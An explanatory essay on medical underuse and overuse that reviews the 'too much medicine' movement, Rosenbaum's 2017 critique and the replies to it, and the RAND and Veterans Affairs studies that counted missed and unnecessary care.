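# Undertreatment and the case against the "too much medicine" critique

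## What underuse and overuse are, and what the two sides claim

Underuse is the failure to give a patient care whose expected benefit clearly exceeds its expected harm. Overuse is care whose expected harm to the patient equals or exceeds its expected benefit. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, as a doctor could judge them at the time, so a treatment that turns out badly for one person may still have been the right choice. Since about 2010, a movement of doctors, researchers and journal editors has argued that rich countries do substantial harm by testing, diagnosing and treating too much. Its slogans are "less is more" and "too much medicine". Its critics answer that missed care causes more deaths than excess care, and that talk of excess frightens people away from treatment that would help them.

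The terms "underuse" and "overuse" predate the dispute. In *The urgent need to improve health care quality*, Chassin and Galvin (1998) sorted the failings of American health care into underuse, overuse and misuse. Misuse roughly means suitable care carried out badly.

### Missed care, excess care and overdiagnosis

The treatment of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, is a simple example of underuse. The condition lets clots form in the heart, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Anticoagulants (blood thinners) prevent many of these strokes. Yet *Evidence for underuse of effective medical services around the world* (Glasziou, Straus and colleagues, 2017) describes a review in which seven of nine studies found fewer than 70% of high-risk patients on such a drug. In a Chinese registry, only 19% of patients with atrial fibrillation who had just had a stroke left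 hospital with a prescription for an anticoagulant. The doctors' most common reason for not prescribing one was worry about bleeding.

A scan ordered in the first six weeks of ordinary back pain is an example of overuse, because most such pain goes away by itself in that time. Rita Redberg, a cardiologist and journal editor writing for the National Academy of Medicine in 2012, listed early back scans and antibiotics for uncomplicated sinusitis among the things doctors could do less often with better results. Rates of overuse vary by service from about 1% to 80% of the relevant patients, according to *Evidence for overuse of medical services around the world* (Brownlee, Chalkidou and colleagues, 2017).

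Overdiagnosis, unlike a false alarm, is the correct detection of a condition that would never have caused the person symptoms or death. For example, a pathologist may correctly identify a cancer that would have stayed harmless until the patient died of something else. *Too much medicine*, The BMJ's campaign page, cites a threefold rise in papillary thyroid cancer over 30 years. The death rate was 0.5 per 100,000 people in both 1979 and 2009. A real epidemic could produce the same figures if better treatment had offset the extra deaths, but that would be quite a coincidence. *Too much medicine; too little care* (Glasziou, Moynihan and colleagues, 2013) attributes the rise to more testing and better instruments.

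Overdiagnosis often leads to overuse, because people who learn that they have cancer tend to want it removed. A test that leads to some overdiagnosis is not necessarily a mistake, though. Cervical screening carries a small risk of overdiagnosis, but Brownlee and colleagues judge that the deaths it prevents outweigh that risk.

Brownlee and colleagues put the majority of tests and treatments in a "grey zone" between the clear cases, where the benefit is small, the evidence is thin, or the right answer depends on what the patient cares about. Anyone who counts underuse or overuse has to decide which of these cases to include, and the totals depend on that decision. Treatment that patients refuse is one example. Glasziou and colleagues define underuse as a failure to deliver affordable care that the patient would have wanted, yet they also count the 26–42% of patients who do not keep to their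 preventive treatment after a heart attack. That count fits their definition only if the patients would have wanted the treatment had they understood it, which cannot be determined from prescription records.

### Where the critique came from

The critique grew out of work that the epidemiologist John Wennberg began in the 1970s, comparing how much care people received in neighbouring American towns. *Overcoming overuse* (Woloshin and Schwartz, 2018) describes the classic finding, a tenfold difference in tonsillectomy rates between two similar towns a few miles apart. Wennberg's group at Dartmouth College then mapped the whole country, using records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers Americans over 65. *Health Care Spending, Quality, and Outcomes* (Fisher, Goodman and colleagues, 2009) reports that by 2006 Medicare spending per person differed more than threefold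 between regions, and that twofold differences remained after adjustment for prices and illness. The expensive regions had 32% more hospital beds per person and 65% more medical specialists. Their patients saw more doctors, had more tests and spent more time in intensive care, but death rates after a heart attack, a hip fracture or a diagnosis of colorectal cancer were higher there.

Fisher and colleagues concluded that supply was driving care, and that much of the extra care did no good. But a difference between two regions could mean that one gets too much care, that the other gets too little, or both, and Glasziou and colleagues point out that the variation alone usually cannot show which. The Dartmouth case therefore depends on patients' outcomes and on the adjustment for how sick they were to begin with. Estimates of waste based on regional comparisons are also far higher than estimates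 from checking individual services. Brownlee and colleagues give 29% of Medicare spending for the regional method and 6–8% of all American health spending for the direct one. Part of that gap is probably due to services that nobody has checked individually.

Medical journals turned the research into a campaign. The BMJ had published a theme issue called "Too much medicine" in 2002, in which the researcher Ray Moynihan accused drug companies of widening the boundaries of disease to sell more products. In May 2010 the American journal *Archives of Internal Medicine* began a series called "Less Is More". Redberg, the journal's editor, traced the idea to the angry reception of an expert panel's report that mammograms did more harm than good for women between 40 and 50. The Choosing Wisely campaign followed in April 2012, with medical societies listing tests and treatments to question. The BMJ's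 own campaign was under way by 2013. That February, in *Winding back the harms of too much medicine*, Moynihan, Glasziou and colleagues (2013) invited abstracts for a conference on preventing overdiagnosis, which met in Dartmouth's home town in September.

The "too much medicine" movement argues that more care is often no better and sometimes worse, that early detection is not always good, and that definitions of disease have widened to include people with little to gain from treatment. It attributes overuse partly to money, fear of lawsuits, discomfort with uncertainty and a public that equates more care with better care. In *Why More Medical Testing Doesn't Always Make Us Healthier*, Davenport (2026) extends the argument to the whole-body scans that companies now sell directly to consumers, with more than 100,000 American customers so far.

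The movement acknowledges underuse. The BMJ's editors say that it can exist alongside overuse in the same population, and Woloshin and Schwartz want the money saved on useless care to pay for care that people are missing. The Lown Institute, an American group that campaigns against overuse, offers a reason why the two coexist in its *Right Care Series in The Lancet*: overuse tends to occur where a service earns revenue, and underuse where nobody has a business reason to promote the service. So the dispute is mostly about the relative size of the two problems, and about what happens when warnings about overuse reach doctors and patients.

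### What the critics claim

The critics' reply contains three claims that people often run together, although any one of them could be true and the others false.

One claim is that underuse is more common than overuse. The Health Care Blog's *Underuse Is Rampant but Overuse Is All We Talk About* (2016) argues this, drawing partly on a large study from RAND, an American research institute, and partly on narrower studies of heart care. The most developed example is coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. A literature review put overuse generally below 20%, while six studies of underuse found rates from 22% to 65%.

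These percentages have different denominators, since underuse is a share of the people who needed the test and overuse is a share of the people who got it. If 100 people need an angiogram and 40 go without, 60 get one appropriately. If a fifth of all angiograms performed are needless, another 15 people get one they don't need. Underuse still affects far more people, which supports the critics. The result would be very different for early back scans, which few people need and many get. The blog's author adds that people who never see a doctor leave no record of the care they missed, so studies of patients undercount underuse. That is a fair point, and overuse has no equivalent, because people have to turn up to receive needless care.

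Another claim is that underuse kills more people than overuse. The Health Care Blog cites a 2005 paper by Rodney Hayward and colleagues, subtitled "Getting too little medical care may be the greatest threat to patient safety". Counting errors cannot establish this, because errors differ so much in severity. A missed anticoagulant matters more than a missed cholesterol check, and a needless angiogram, which in rare cases causes a stroke or death, matters more than a needless blood test. The evidence on consequences is also poor on both sides. Brownlee and colleagues concede that researchers have not quantified the harms of overuse well. Glasziou and colleagues say much the same about underuse, where most research has gone into testing remedies. Counting deaths would also leave out much of the harm that the movement describes: fear, side effects and years spent as a patient for no reason.

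The critics also claim that warnings about excess reduce care that helps. The best-known version of this claim is in Rosenbaum's *The Less-Is-More Crusade* (2017). An earlier version came from a reader of *Too much medicine; too little care*, who objected that treatment of known risk factors, such as high blood pressure and raised cholesterol, had proven benefits and did not belong under that heading. Supporting the claim requires evidence that people received less care because of the warnings. It also requires evidence that those people stood to gain from the care, because the movement intends to reduce treatment among people who have nothing to gain.

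### Why one drug can be both underused and overused

How much a patient gains from a treatment depends on their risk without it. In an invented example, a drug cuts every patient's chance of a heart attack over ten years by a quarter, which is a relative risk reduction of 25%. An advertiser could truthfully quote that figure to all of them. The absolute risk reduction, which is the risk without treatment minus the risk with it, is larger for patients who start at higher risk. For a man whose starting risk is 20%, the drug lowers it to 15%, a reduction of 5 percentage points. For a man who starts at 4%, it lowers the risk to 3%, a reduction of 1 point.

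The number needed to treat is how many people must take the drug for a stated time to prevent one event. It equals one divided by the absolute risk reduction. For men at 20% risk it is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. For men at 4% risk it is 100, so 99 of every 100 who take the tablets for ten years get the result they would have had anyway.

Now suppose the drug seriously harms 0.5% of the people who take it over the same ten years, whatever their starting risk. If the harm is exactly as bad as a heart attack, the drug breaks even where

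starting risk × 0.25 = 0.005

which gives a starting risk of 2%. Below that level the drug does more harm than good on average, and above it the benefit grows while the harm stays put.

| Starting risk | Number needed to treat | Heart attacks prevented per 1,000 users | Serious harms per 1,000 users | Net gain per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 2.5 | 5 | −2.5 |
| 2% | 200 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
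| 4% | 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 40 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 20% | 20 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

The break-even point depends on the patient's values. The drug is worth taking at any risk above 1% for a patient who thinks the side effect is half as bad as a heart attack, but only above 4% for one who thinks it is twice as bad. The assumption of constant harm is also only approximate. Old age, for instance, raises both the risk of stroke and the risk of bleeding on an anticoagulant.

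Suppose a town has 400 people at 10% risk who are not taking this drug and 400 people at 1% risk who are. Without the drug, the high-risk group has 10 more heart attacks and 2 fewer serious harms, a net loss of 8. With it, the low-risk group has 1 fewer heart attack and 2 more serious harms, a net loss of 1. Underuse and overuse are equally common in this town, but underuse does eight times the damage. If there were 4,000 low-risk users instead, their net loss would be 10, slightly worse than the loss from underuse. So either claim, that underuse is more common or that it does more harm, can be true when the other is false. A campaign to prescribe the drug either less or more across the board would help one group in the town and hurt the other.

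American heart specialists lowered the threshold for diagnosing high blood pressure from 140 to 130 systolic (the higher number in a reading). According to Woloshin and Schwartz, an international working group that included overdiagnosis researchers then assessed the change. The group found no net benefit for 25 million newly labelled people at low risk, whom the guideline advised to change their diet and exercise. But it found that the evidence supported drug treatment to get below 130 for three million people at higher cardiovascular risk.

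### Why neither harm shows in a single patient

Doctors estimate starting risk with calculators. *When Risk Becomes Disease* (Balin, 2026) describes one called PREVENT, which uses age, blood pressure, cholesterol and a few other details to estimate a patient's ten-year chance of a heart attack or stroke. A doctor cannot tell from an estimate of 10% whether a particular patient will have one.

The doctor also does not find out afterwards what the treatment did. In the invented example, 100 of 1,000 untreated people at 10% risk have a heart attack. The drug would have spared 25 of them, but no examination can show which 25. Overuse is just as hard to see. A woman whose surgeon has removed a small thyroid cancer cannot learn whether it would ever have harmed her, and she has good reason to believe that the operation saved her life. It is also often unclear whether a drug caused a patient's muscle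 pain or dizzy spells, because people who take no drug get them too.

Both sides therefore depend on statistical estimates. To measure missed care, researchers estimate how many more heart attacks occurred in a trial's untreated group than in the group given the drug, then how many people outside the trial are going without it. To measure overdiagnosis, they estimate how many of the cancers doctors found would never have caused trouble, usually by comparing the rise in diagnoses with the trend in deaths.

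## The 2017 attack on "less is more" and the replies to it

In December 2017, Lisa Rosenbaum, a Boston cardiologist and national correspondent of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published "The Less-Is-More Crusade" in that journal. She attacked the most quoted estimate in the dispute, that about 30% of American health spending is waste, which she had once believed. Rosenbaum agreed that reducing unnecessary care was important, but she complained that the "less is more" movement had pursued waste with missionary zeal and had oversimplified how much of it there is, what causes it and how to remove it.

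Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz answered her in The BMJ in May 2018. Both were professors at Dartmouth, where the regional research was based, and they disclosed that many of the people she called zealots were their mentors, colleagues and friends.

### The 30% estimate

Most people credit the estimate to the Dartmouth researchers' comparisons between regions. According to *Looking at the 'Less is More' Narrative* (2018), a summary of the essay by the blogger gutsandgrowth, Rosenbaum objected that these comparisons did not adjust enough for local prices or for how sick the patients were. She also made the familiar point that variation can reflect underuse, and cited two studies in which patients did better where hospitals provided more care.

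One study, by economists at MIT, addressed the problem that sicker patients may go to different hospitals. Ambulance companies tend to favour particular hospitals, so where a patient goes depends, more or less at random, on which company answers the call. Patients taken to higher-spending hospitals were less likely to die within a year, largely because those hospitals treated them more intensively. The other study followed Medicare patients whom emergency departments had sent home. Those sent home by the hospitals that admitted the fewest patients were 3.4 times as likely to die within a week as those sent home by the hospitals that admitted the most, even though the low-admitting hospitals tended to serve healthier populations.

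The ambulance study is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of regions, because the patients' health had little effect on which hospital they went to. But it covers emergencies, where intensive treatment has the best chance of saving a life, so it has little bearing on back scans or thyroid cancers. A hospital could also save lives with part of its extra spending and waste the rest. The emergency-department study is weaker, since hospitals that admit few patients may be worse in other ways.

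Woloshin and Schwartz replied that published estimates of waste range from 6% to 47%, because so much care falls in a grey zone, and that even the lowest represents trillions of dollars. That cannot be true of a single year, since the National Academy of Medicine's *Less Is More* put annual American health spending at $2.5 trillion, and 6% of that is $150 billion. This is still a huge sum, and Rosenbaum never denied that waste exists. But nobody can promise a particular saving from estimates that differ almost eightfold, so the range supports her objection to the 30% figure.

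The Dartmouth side has a better answer on adjustment, because the charge that it ignored prices, illness and socioeconomic status is wrong. Its regional figures already adjusted for prices and illness. In Health Beat's *Getting the Facts Right*, Elliott Fisher explains that his group also adjusted for socioeconomic status when it compared academic hospitals, and still found large differences. But adjustment can only account for differences that appear in the records, and the ambulance study suggests that unrecorded differences may matter.

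Michael Millenson, a former journalist who had covered the subject since the 1980s, responded differently in The Health Care Blog's *NEJM Blasts “Crusade,” Omits that Its Former Editor Launched It*. He traced the 30% figure to Arnold Relman, who edited the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 1977 to 1991. Relman put waste at 15 to 20% or more in 1985, 20% in 1988, 20 to 30% in 1990 and at least a third in 1991. Millenson wanted to embarrass the journal for leaving this out, but he also describes Relman's figures as essentially opinions, which supports Rosenbaum's argument. A reader commented below the article that another much-cited source, a 2011 report from the Institute of Medicine, reached 30% by counting administration, prices and fraud along with unnecessary services. Doctors could not recover the money lost to those first three categories by ordering fewer scans.

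Newer figures are not much more reliable. *2018 Update on Medical Overuse* (Morgan, Dhruva and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which American doctors guessed that 21% of care was unnecessary. Rosemary Gibson, a prominent critic of overuse, believed it was pervasive but said in an interview reproduced in Running Hospital's *Wachter and Gibson on overuse* (2014): "We don't measure the extent of overuse so we don't know its magnitude."

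### Removing waste without removing useful care

Rosenbaum imagined an inexperienced cardiologist who refers every patient with chest pain for coronary angiography. He works for an accountable care organisation, a group of American doctors and hospitals that can keep part of what it saves the insurer. The practice manager tells him to refer fewer people. Rosenbaum asked how anyone would know whether the cardiologist had stopped referring patients who needed the test.

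A hypothetical example shows why this question is hard. Suppose he sees 100 patients with chest pain, of whom 20 need an angiogram, and the manager tells him to refer only 50. If he picks no better than chance, he misses 10 of the 20 and spares 40 of the others an unnecessary test. If he picks well, he might miss just one of the 20 and spare 49 of the others, but the manager sees 50 referrals in both cases.

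Woloshin and Schwartz answered that the health system should not ignore such a doctor, because needless angiograms can do harm. This is true, but Rosenbaum had asked how to correct him safely. Their answer to that question is that reform should resemble a Swiss Army knife, not a sledgehammer. Their tools include aids to clinical decisions, guidelines written by doctors, feedback from colleagues, checks for unintended consequences and, above all, decisions that doctors and patients make together. The Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, describes a cardiology pilot of such shared decisions. At one hospital, patients watched a video about the risks and benefits of heart procedures and filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms before meeting the cardiologist.

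Woloshin and Schwartz concede, however, that only peer feedback is common and that the other approaches "remain aspirational". Their position is therefore close to that of Rosenbaum, who wrote that "it's not clear that we have the evidence-based knowledge to reduce waste safely". They are more hopeful than she is about approaches that few doctors use yet. Only studies of actual cutbacks in care can show who is right.

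*Has “Less is More” gone too far?*, the Lown Institute's reply by the policy analyst Judith Garber, came out within about a week of the essay. It grants that "less is more" is not a general rule, that value is hard to define and that many services fall in a grey area. But it also calls some treatments useless or worse for the patients who typically get them: keyhole surgery for knee arthritis, benzodiazepine sleeping pills for old people, and vertebroplasty (injecting cement into the spine) for low back pain. This is a stronger answer than the Swiss Army knife analogy. If a treatment helps almost nobody with a condition, doctors can stop giving it without having to pick out the few who need it. They therefore avoid the young cardiologist's problem, which arises for services like angiography that some patients badly need.

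Rosenbaum made a related point about scans for blood clots in the lungs. As Agud Fernández (2018) summarises it in *La cruzada de “menos es más”*, a test can be inefficient without being overused, because missing a clot does far more harm than an extra scan. If a missed clot is 100 times as bad as a needless scan, scanning is worthwhile whenever the chance of a clot is above about 1%. Doctors would then be right to scan patients with a 2% chance, even though 98 out of 100 scans would find nothing. The threshold depends on the ratio of harms, and if a missed clot were only 10 times as bad, it would rise to about 9%.

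Saurabh Jha, a radiologist, defended Rosenbaum on this point in The Health Care Blog's *Dr. Nuance versus the Crusaders of the Lost Art*, although he calls himself a "less-is-more apostle" and thinks she worries too little about waste. He complains that the movement will not admit the trade-offs in its programme. He recalls that doctors used to insert feeding tubes through the nose without any X-ray. The tube reached the stomach about 98 times in 100, but occasionally it went into a lung. Hospitals now treat that as an error that must never happen, so doctors take several X-rays along the way. Whether those X-rays are waste depends on how much preventing the rare accident is worth.

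Jha says he would accept fewer tests and a few missed catastrophes, and asks who will join him. He dismisses "right care", the Lown Institute's phrase, as a way of pretending that no choice is necessary. He is right as long as doctors keep judging patients in the same way, because a higher bar for testing then means more missed cases. But a better way of judging can reduce both needless tests and missed cases, as it did for the cardiologist who picked well. Jha also allows that some choices are easy. He thinks treating thyroid lumps found by accident does so much more harm than good that there is hardly a trade-off to discuss.

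The movement also expects the savings to pay for missed care. Vikas Saini, the Lown Institute's president, makes much the same argument in the institute's *Dr. Vikas Saini on why more healthcare isn’t always better*, where he talks of freeing both money and staff. Jha thinks this holds in a system with a fixed budget but doubts it does in the United States, where profitable overuse helps pay for services that lose money. A hospital that gives up needless stents might close an unprofitable clinic. Without a plan for where the savings go, reducing overuse may not reduce underuse.

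### Greed and other motives

Rosenbaum wrote that the "presumed primacy of greed" had drawn the debate away from evidence. Doctors may do many procedures because colleagues refer patients to them for their skill, and they may order tests out of insecurity or fear of a lawsuit.

The two sides disagree less about this argument than their tone suggests. Woloshin and Schwartz agree that money is not the only cause of overuse, and the Lown Institute points out that overuse also occurs in countries that do not pay doctors by the procedure. Woloshin and Schwartz then cite opioid marketing to show how powerful commercial interests can be, but that is evidence about drug companies, not about the doctors Rosenbaum was defending.

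The Lown Institute's later study, *More heart specialists, more low-value stents*, is more relevant. It covers nearly 1,600 American hospitals. In regions with the most doctors who insert stents (small tubes that hold an artery open), a larger share of the procedures went to patients with stable heart disease, who were unlikely to benefit. Either greed or sincere enthusiasm for the procedure among people trained to perform it would produce this pattern, and regional figures cannot separate the two.

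Her opponents speculated about motives as well. Morgan and colleagues suggested that she was probably speaking for doctors who resist questions about their practices and fear a loss of autonomy. Perhaps she was, but that does not affect whether the 30% figure is sound or whether the cardiologist can safely cut his referrals.

### The troponin study

Rosenbaum also accused overdiagnosis researchers of counting only the harms of widening the definition of a disease. Her counterexample was a study of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Nicholas Mills and colleagues at Edinburgh studied patients admitted to hospital with a suspected heart attack, before and after a lower troponin level began to count as a sign of one. Patients with slightly raised levels did better when their doctors knew the result.

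Woloshin and Schwartz reply that this is exactly the kind of evidence they want. They say they do not oppose every wider definition and ask only that somebody show a net benefit first. Guideline panels often skip that step. Woloshin and Schwartz count 10 of 14 major American panels that widened a definition between 2000 and 2013 without assessing whether patients would benefit. This is a good reply, because if Rosenbaum was attacking the view that wider definitions are always bad, her critics do not hold it. The study does show that a wider definition can help people, but a before-and-after comparison is fairly weak proof, because other parts of patients' care may have improved over the same period.

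Later experience with troponin tests supports the critics of overdiagnosis. Laboratories adopted even more sensitive tests, and doctors used them on many people who had no obvious sign of a heart attack. Morgan and colleagues describe an American hospital where only 16% of patients with a positive result had had a heart attack. According to Healio's *Heart attack overdiagnosis not benign; ‘mindful interpretation’ of troponin needed* (2024), overreliance on the sensitive tests has increased wrong and needless diagnoses, which lead to further tests, bills and trouble with insurance. In a case from *Lown Right Care*, a man went to hospital after nearly fainting and had the test because it was routine at his age. The result was slightly high, and a cardiologist told him he might have had a small heart attack.

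These findings don't contradict the Edinburgh study. Its patients were in hospital because doctors already suspected a heart attack, so a slightly raised level was more likely to mean one. The same level in a man who feels dizzy is more likely to come from something else.

### Bias in journals and newspapers

Rosenbaum thought journals and newspapers had become too inclined to publish stories about excessive medical care. She argued that readers know a drug company wants to sell its drug, but that they don't discount the opinion of a doctor who campaigns against overuse.

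Rosenbaum's main example was the coverage of ORBITA, a British trial of stents for stable angina (chest pain that comes on predictably with effort). Half of the patients got a stent and the rest got a sham procedure, and no patient knew which. The stents did not increase how long patients could exercise. In *A reaction to ORBITA*, Jha (2017) found doctors' responses entirely predictable, with some gloating and others defensive. Rosenbaum warned against writing stents off, since they help some patients with stable angina. The Lown Institute agreed that they almost certainly do, but asked why nobody had worked out which patients benefit before the procedure spread around the world.

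Woloshin and Schwartz checked the two news stories that Rosenbaum cited. Health News Review, a media watchdog, had given the *New York Times* report four stars out of five and praised its discussion of the trial's limits. *The Atlantic* had also quoted experts on those limits. Woloshin and Schwartz knew of no systematic study showing that journalists exaggerate findings for "less" more than findings for "more". They also said, without giving evidence, that enthusiastic coverage of new treatments is "no doubt more common". They are probably right, but both sides relied on impressions.

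As for the journals, Woloshin and Schwartz note that The BMJ itself published the emergency-department study that Rosenbaum used against the movement. The Lown Institute adds that the field is small and new, with only a few dozen publications on overuse before 2007 and 1,224 in 2016 alone. It says that three-quarters of American doctors had never heard of Choosing Wisely, and believes that most Americans still equate more care with better care. But Morgan and colleagues report a national poll on ageing in which only 14% agreed that more treatment is usually better, and 25% thought that their own clinicians had recommended things they did not need. If attitudes are shifting in that way, Rosenbaum's worry about the movement's influence is more reasonable than the Lown Institute allows.

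### The objection from supporters of wider coverage

A separate attack on the overuse story had come from the political left two years before Rosenbaum's. Deborah Levine and Jessica Mulligan published "Overutilization, Overutilized" in a health policy journal in April 2015. Physicians for a National Health Program, which campaigns for a single public insurer in the United States, reproduced the paper's conclusion in *The harm done by the overutilization narrative*.

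Levine and Mulligan trace the idea to insurance experts of the mid-twentieth century, who feared that heavy use of care would ruin voluntary insurance. Over the next sixty years, insurers tried to curb use by making doctors ask permission before some treatments, paying them a fixed sum per patient, and charging patients a larger share of the bill. Costs kept rising, which Levine and Mulligan attribute largely to high prices. Meanwhile, 31.7 million insured Americans were spending so much of their income on medical bills that researchers classed them as underinsured. Levine and Mulligan also argue that the fear of overuse made covering the uninsured look like a threat to the system.

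Don McCanne, commenting on the article for PNHP, adds that much of the waste may be impossible to recover because nobody can write guidelines precise enough for complicated patients. Rosenbaum's doubt about the young cardiologist is much the same, though she was defending doctors' judgement and McCanne was arguing for public insurance.

This objection concerns how people have used the overuse story, which could be true even if insurers have abused it. Woloshin and Schwartz do not propose charging patients more. Charges reduce use without anyone deciding which care a patient needs, so they are closer to the sledgehammer that Woloshin and Schwartz reject. Supporters of wider coverage have also used the story. Relman argued in 1991 that eliminating waste would let the country afford all appropriate care for everyone, including the uninsured. But Levine and Mulligan fairly complain that patients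 bear the risk. An insurer can cite the 30% figure to justify a charge, and the patient is harmed if that charge stops them from filling a useful prescription.

### Rosenbaum's later position

Woloshin and Schwartz discussed how the debate was splitting into camps on a podcast The BMJ released when their essay appeared. Rosenbaum has since turned to the doctor's role. In April 2026, she discussed on the cardiology podcast *The Bob Harrington Show* whether the loss of trust in medicine reflects patients' wish for more control.

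In 2017 Rosenbaum doubted that anyone could measure the value of care well enough to base policy on it. Her essay *Immeasurable Excellence* (2025), part of a series on primary care, argues more broadly that medicine gives too much weight to what it can measure. Her main evidence is itself quantitative, which is a little awkward for that argument. The economist Adrienne Sabety found that when a primary care doctor leaves, deaths, emergency visits and hospital stays rise among that doctor's patients over the following year. Medicare spends about $46,000 more for each doctor who leaves. Only 23% of the patients form a new relationship with a primary care doctor, and the harm is greater where the old relationship had lasted longer. Rosenbaum welcomes the study but thinks such a relationship would be worth keeping even if nobody could measure its benefit.

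She also describes a middle-aged woman with a cough and a slight fever. An urgent care clinic diagnosed an ordinary infection. A few days later her own doctor found nothing alarming on examination but sensed something was wrong, ignored the algorithms and ordered a CT scan. It showed a large clot in the arteries of her lungs, and surgeons removed it that day. The scan may well have saved her life. But whether doctors should order more scans on instinct also depends on how many such scans find nothing, and what happens to those patients afterwards.

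## Studies that counted missed and unnecessary care together

Most researchers study either missed care or unnecessary care, so comparing the two usually means combining findings about different patients. Kip Sullivan, who wrote the 2016 article on underuse in The Health Care Blog, knew of only two studies that had looked for both across many services. Each found far more underuse than overuse, and much of the critics' case that underuse is the more common problem depends on these two studies.

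### The RAND study of 12 American cities

McGlynn, Asch and colleagues (2003), in *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States*, measured how much recommended care people received in 12 metropolitan areas. RAND staff chose 30 conditions that were leading causes of illness, death or use of health care, and added preventive care. Staff doctors then proposed indicators based on national guidelines and the medical literature. Each indicator was something a doctor should do, or avoid doing, for a specific kind of patient. One was to give inhaled steroids to asthma patients on long-term steroid tablets, and another was to avoid prolonged bed rest for patients with acute back pain. Four panels of nine experts scored the proposals from 1 to 9 for validity, and RAND kept those with a median score of at least 7. The study used 439 of them.

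Between October 1998 and August 2000, the researchers telephoned a random sample of adults to ask about their health and for permission to copy two years of their medical records. Nurses spent about 50 minutes reviewing each chart. The final analysis covered 6,712 people, 37% of the eligible adults.

"The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States" (2003) found that American adults received 54.9% of recommended care. The figure was similar for preventive, acute and chronic care, but it ranged from 78.7% for cataracts to 10.5% for alcohol dependence. Only 45% of heart attack patients got a beta blocker, a drug that lowers their long-term risk of death by 23%. The researchers also classified each quality indicator by whether underuse or overuse was the more likely problem. The failure rate was 46.3% on the underuse indicators and 11.3% on the overuse indicators.

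### What the two percentages measure

People often misreport these figures, partly because McGlynn and colleagues did so themselves. In a sentence that Sullivan quotes, they wrote that 46.3% "of participants" did not receive recommended care, and that 11.3% of participants received care that was not recommended and was potentially harmful. The percentages are shares of occasions, not of people. The researchers counted one occasion each time a patient's situation called for an item on the list, then divided the occasions handled correctly by all the occasions. The 6,712 participants had 98,649 occasions between them, an average of about 16 each. A woman who saw three doctors could count three times towards the indicator for noting whether a patient smokes. With that many occasions per person and a failure rate near one half, almost everyone must have missed some recommended care.

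Patients did not get recommended care on 46.3% of the occasions that called for it. Doctors made one of the listed overuse mistakes on 11.3% of the occasions when they could have. For example, one indicator was to avoid the drug nifedipine after a heart attack, and its denominator is heart attack patients, not prescriptions for nifedipine. The study therefore does not show that 11.3% of the care Americans received was unnecessary, and that number is not comparable with the 30% estimate of waste. A diagram in the review of underuse by Glasziou and colleagues wrongly presents the study's overall result as a share of "clinical encounters", although one visit can include many items.

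The published totals also allow a rough estimate of how often the study tested for overuse. The overall failure rate was 100 − 54.9, or 45.1%. If every indicator tested for one problem or the other, and *x* is the share of occasions that tested for overuse, then

46.3 × (1 − *x*) + 11.3 × *x* = 45.1

which makes *x* about 0.03. Only some 3,400 of the 98,649 occasions gave anyone a chance to record overuse. They produced about 380 mistakes, against roughly 44,000 items of missed care. That ratio, more than 100 to 1, mostly reflects what was on the checklist.

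The ratio of the two percentages, about 4 to 1, corrects for the number of chances for each kind of error, but not for which kinds of overuse were on the list. Three of the 36 sample indicators in the article test for overuse: long bed rest for back pain, nifedipine after a heart attack, and the wrong first drug for a migraine. The nurses could count something as a mistake only if a panel had agreed that it was one, so the list left out most care of uncertain value, which is the subject of much of the argument about overuse. A checklist based on guidelines would also miss most overdiagnosis, because an operation that correctly follows the guideline scores as good care even if the cancer would never have caused trouble.

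The missed items also differ greatly in importance. The table divides the occasions by what the doctor or nurse needed to do. The last column is approximate because the researchers weighted their percentages to represent the whole population.

| What the patient needed | Occasions | Handled correctly | Approximate lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about history and habits | 36,032 | 43.4% | 20,400 |
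| Physical examination | 19,428 | 62.9% | 7,200 |
| Laboratory test or scan | 18,605 | 61.7% | 7,100 |
| Vaccination | 9,748 | 65.7% | 3,300 |
| Counselling or education | 3,806 | 18.3% | 3,100 |
| Medication | 8,389 | 68.6% | 2,600 |
| Visit or other intervention | 4,329 | 73.4% | 1,200 |
| Surgery | 312 | 56.9% | 130 |

Nearly half of the lapses were questions that nobody had asked, or at least had not recorded. Medication lapses, including the missing beta blockers, made up about 6%. Some of the other lapses were probably care that was given but not recorded. For instance, only 15% of elderly participants had a flu vaccination in their charts, but 85% said they had received one. The researchers used patients' reports to correct the scores for vaccinations and some other items, and estimated that a different method might have raised the overall score by as much as 10 percentage points.

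The missed care still does harm. McGlynn and colleagues cite estimates that proper use of the pneumococcal vaccine would prevent nearly 10,000 deaths a year in the United States, that annual stool tests for bowel cancer would prevent about 9,600, and that poor control of blood pressure contributes to many more deaths. They give no estimate of deaths from overuse.

*The First National Report Card on Quality of Health Care in America* (McGlynn, Asch and colleagues, 2006), RAND's later summary, adds a study of frail elderly patients that used a similar scoring method. Among patients who had received an average of 44% of recommended care, 28% died within three years, compared with 18% of those who had received about 62%. This suggests that missed care matters, though doctors may also have skipped routine items for patients who were already dying.

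### Errors in the care of American veterans

The other study that Sullivan relied on used doctors' judgement instead of a checklist. In *Sins of omission*, Hayward, Asch and Hogan (2005) randomly sampled 621 patients from 12 Veterans Affairs health systems, which treat American military veterans. Doctors read each patient's full hospital and clinic records and described any problems they saw in the care. The researchers then sorted these problems into errors of omission, which meant failing to act when action was warranted, and errors of commission, which meant acting when it was not.

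The reviewers found 2,917 errors, and 82% of patients had at least one over 13 months. Of the errors the researchers could classify, 95.7% were underuse. About a third of the omissions were gaps in diagnostic testing, a quarter were incomplete histories or examinations, and a fifth were medicines that patients needed but did not get.

The 95.7% here is a percentage of errors, not of patients or occasions, so it doesn't measure how often care went wrong. Doctors who made few errors could produce the same figure as doctors who made many. The remaining 4.3% includes misuse as well as overuse, so overuse alone made up an even smaller share of errors.

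The reviewers could object to anything they noticed in a record, so RAND's problem of a one-sided checklist does not arise here in the same form. But a missing blood pressure drug is easy to notice when the chart shows repeated high readings, while an unnecessary blood test looks like ordinary care. Overuse may also be less common at Veterans Affairs than in the rest of American medicine, because its doctors are salaried and earn nothing from an extra procedure.

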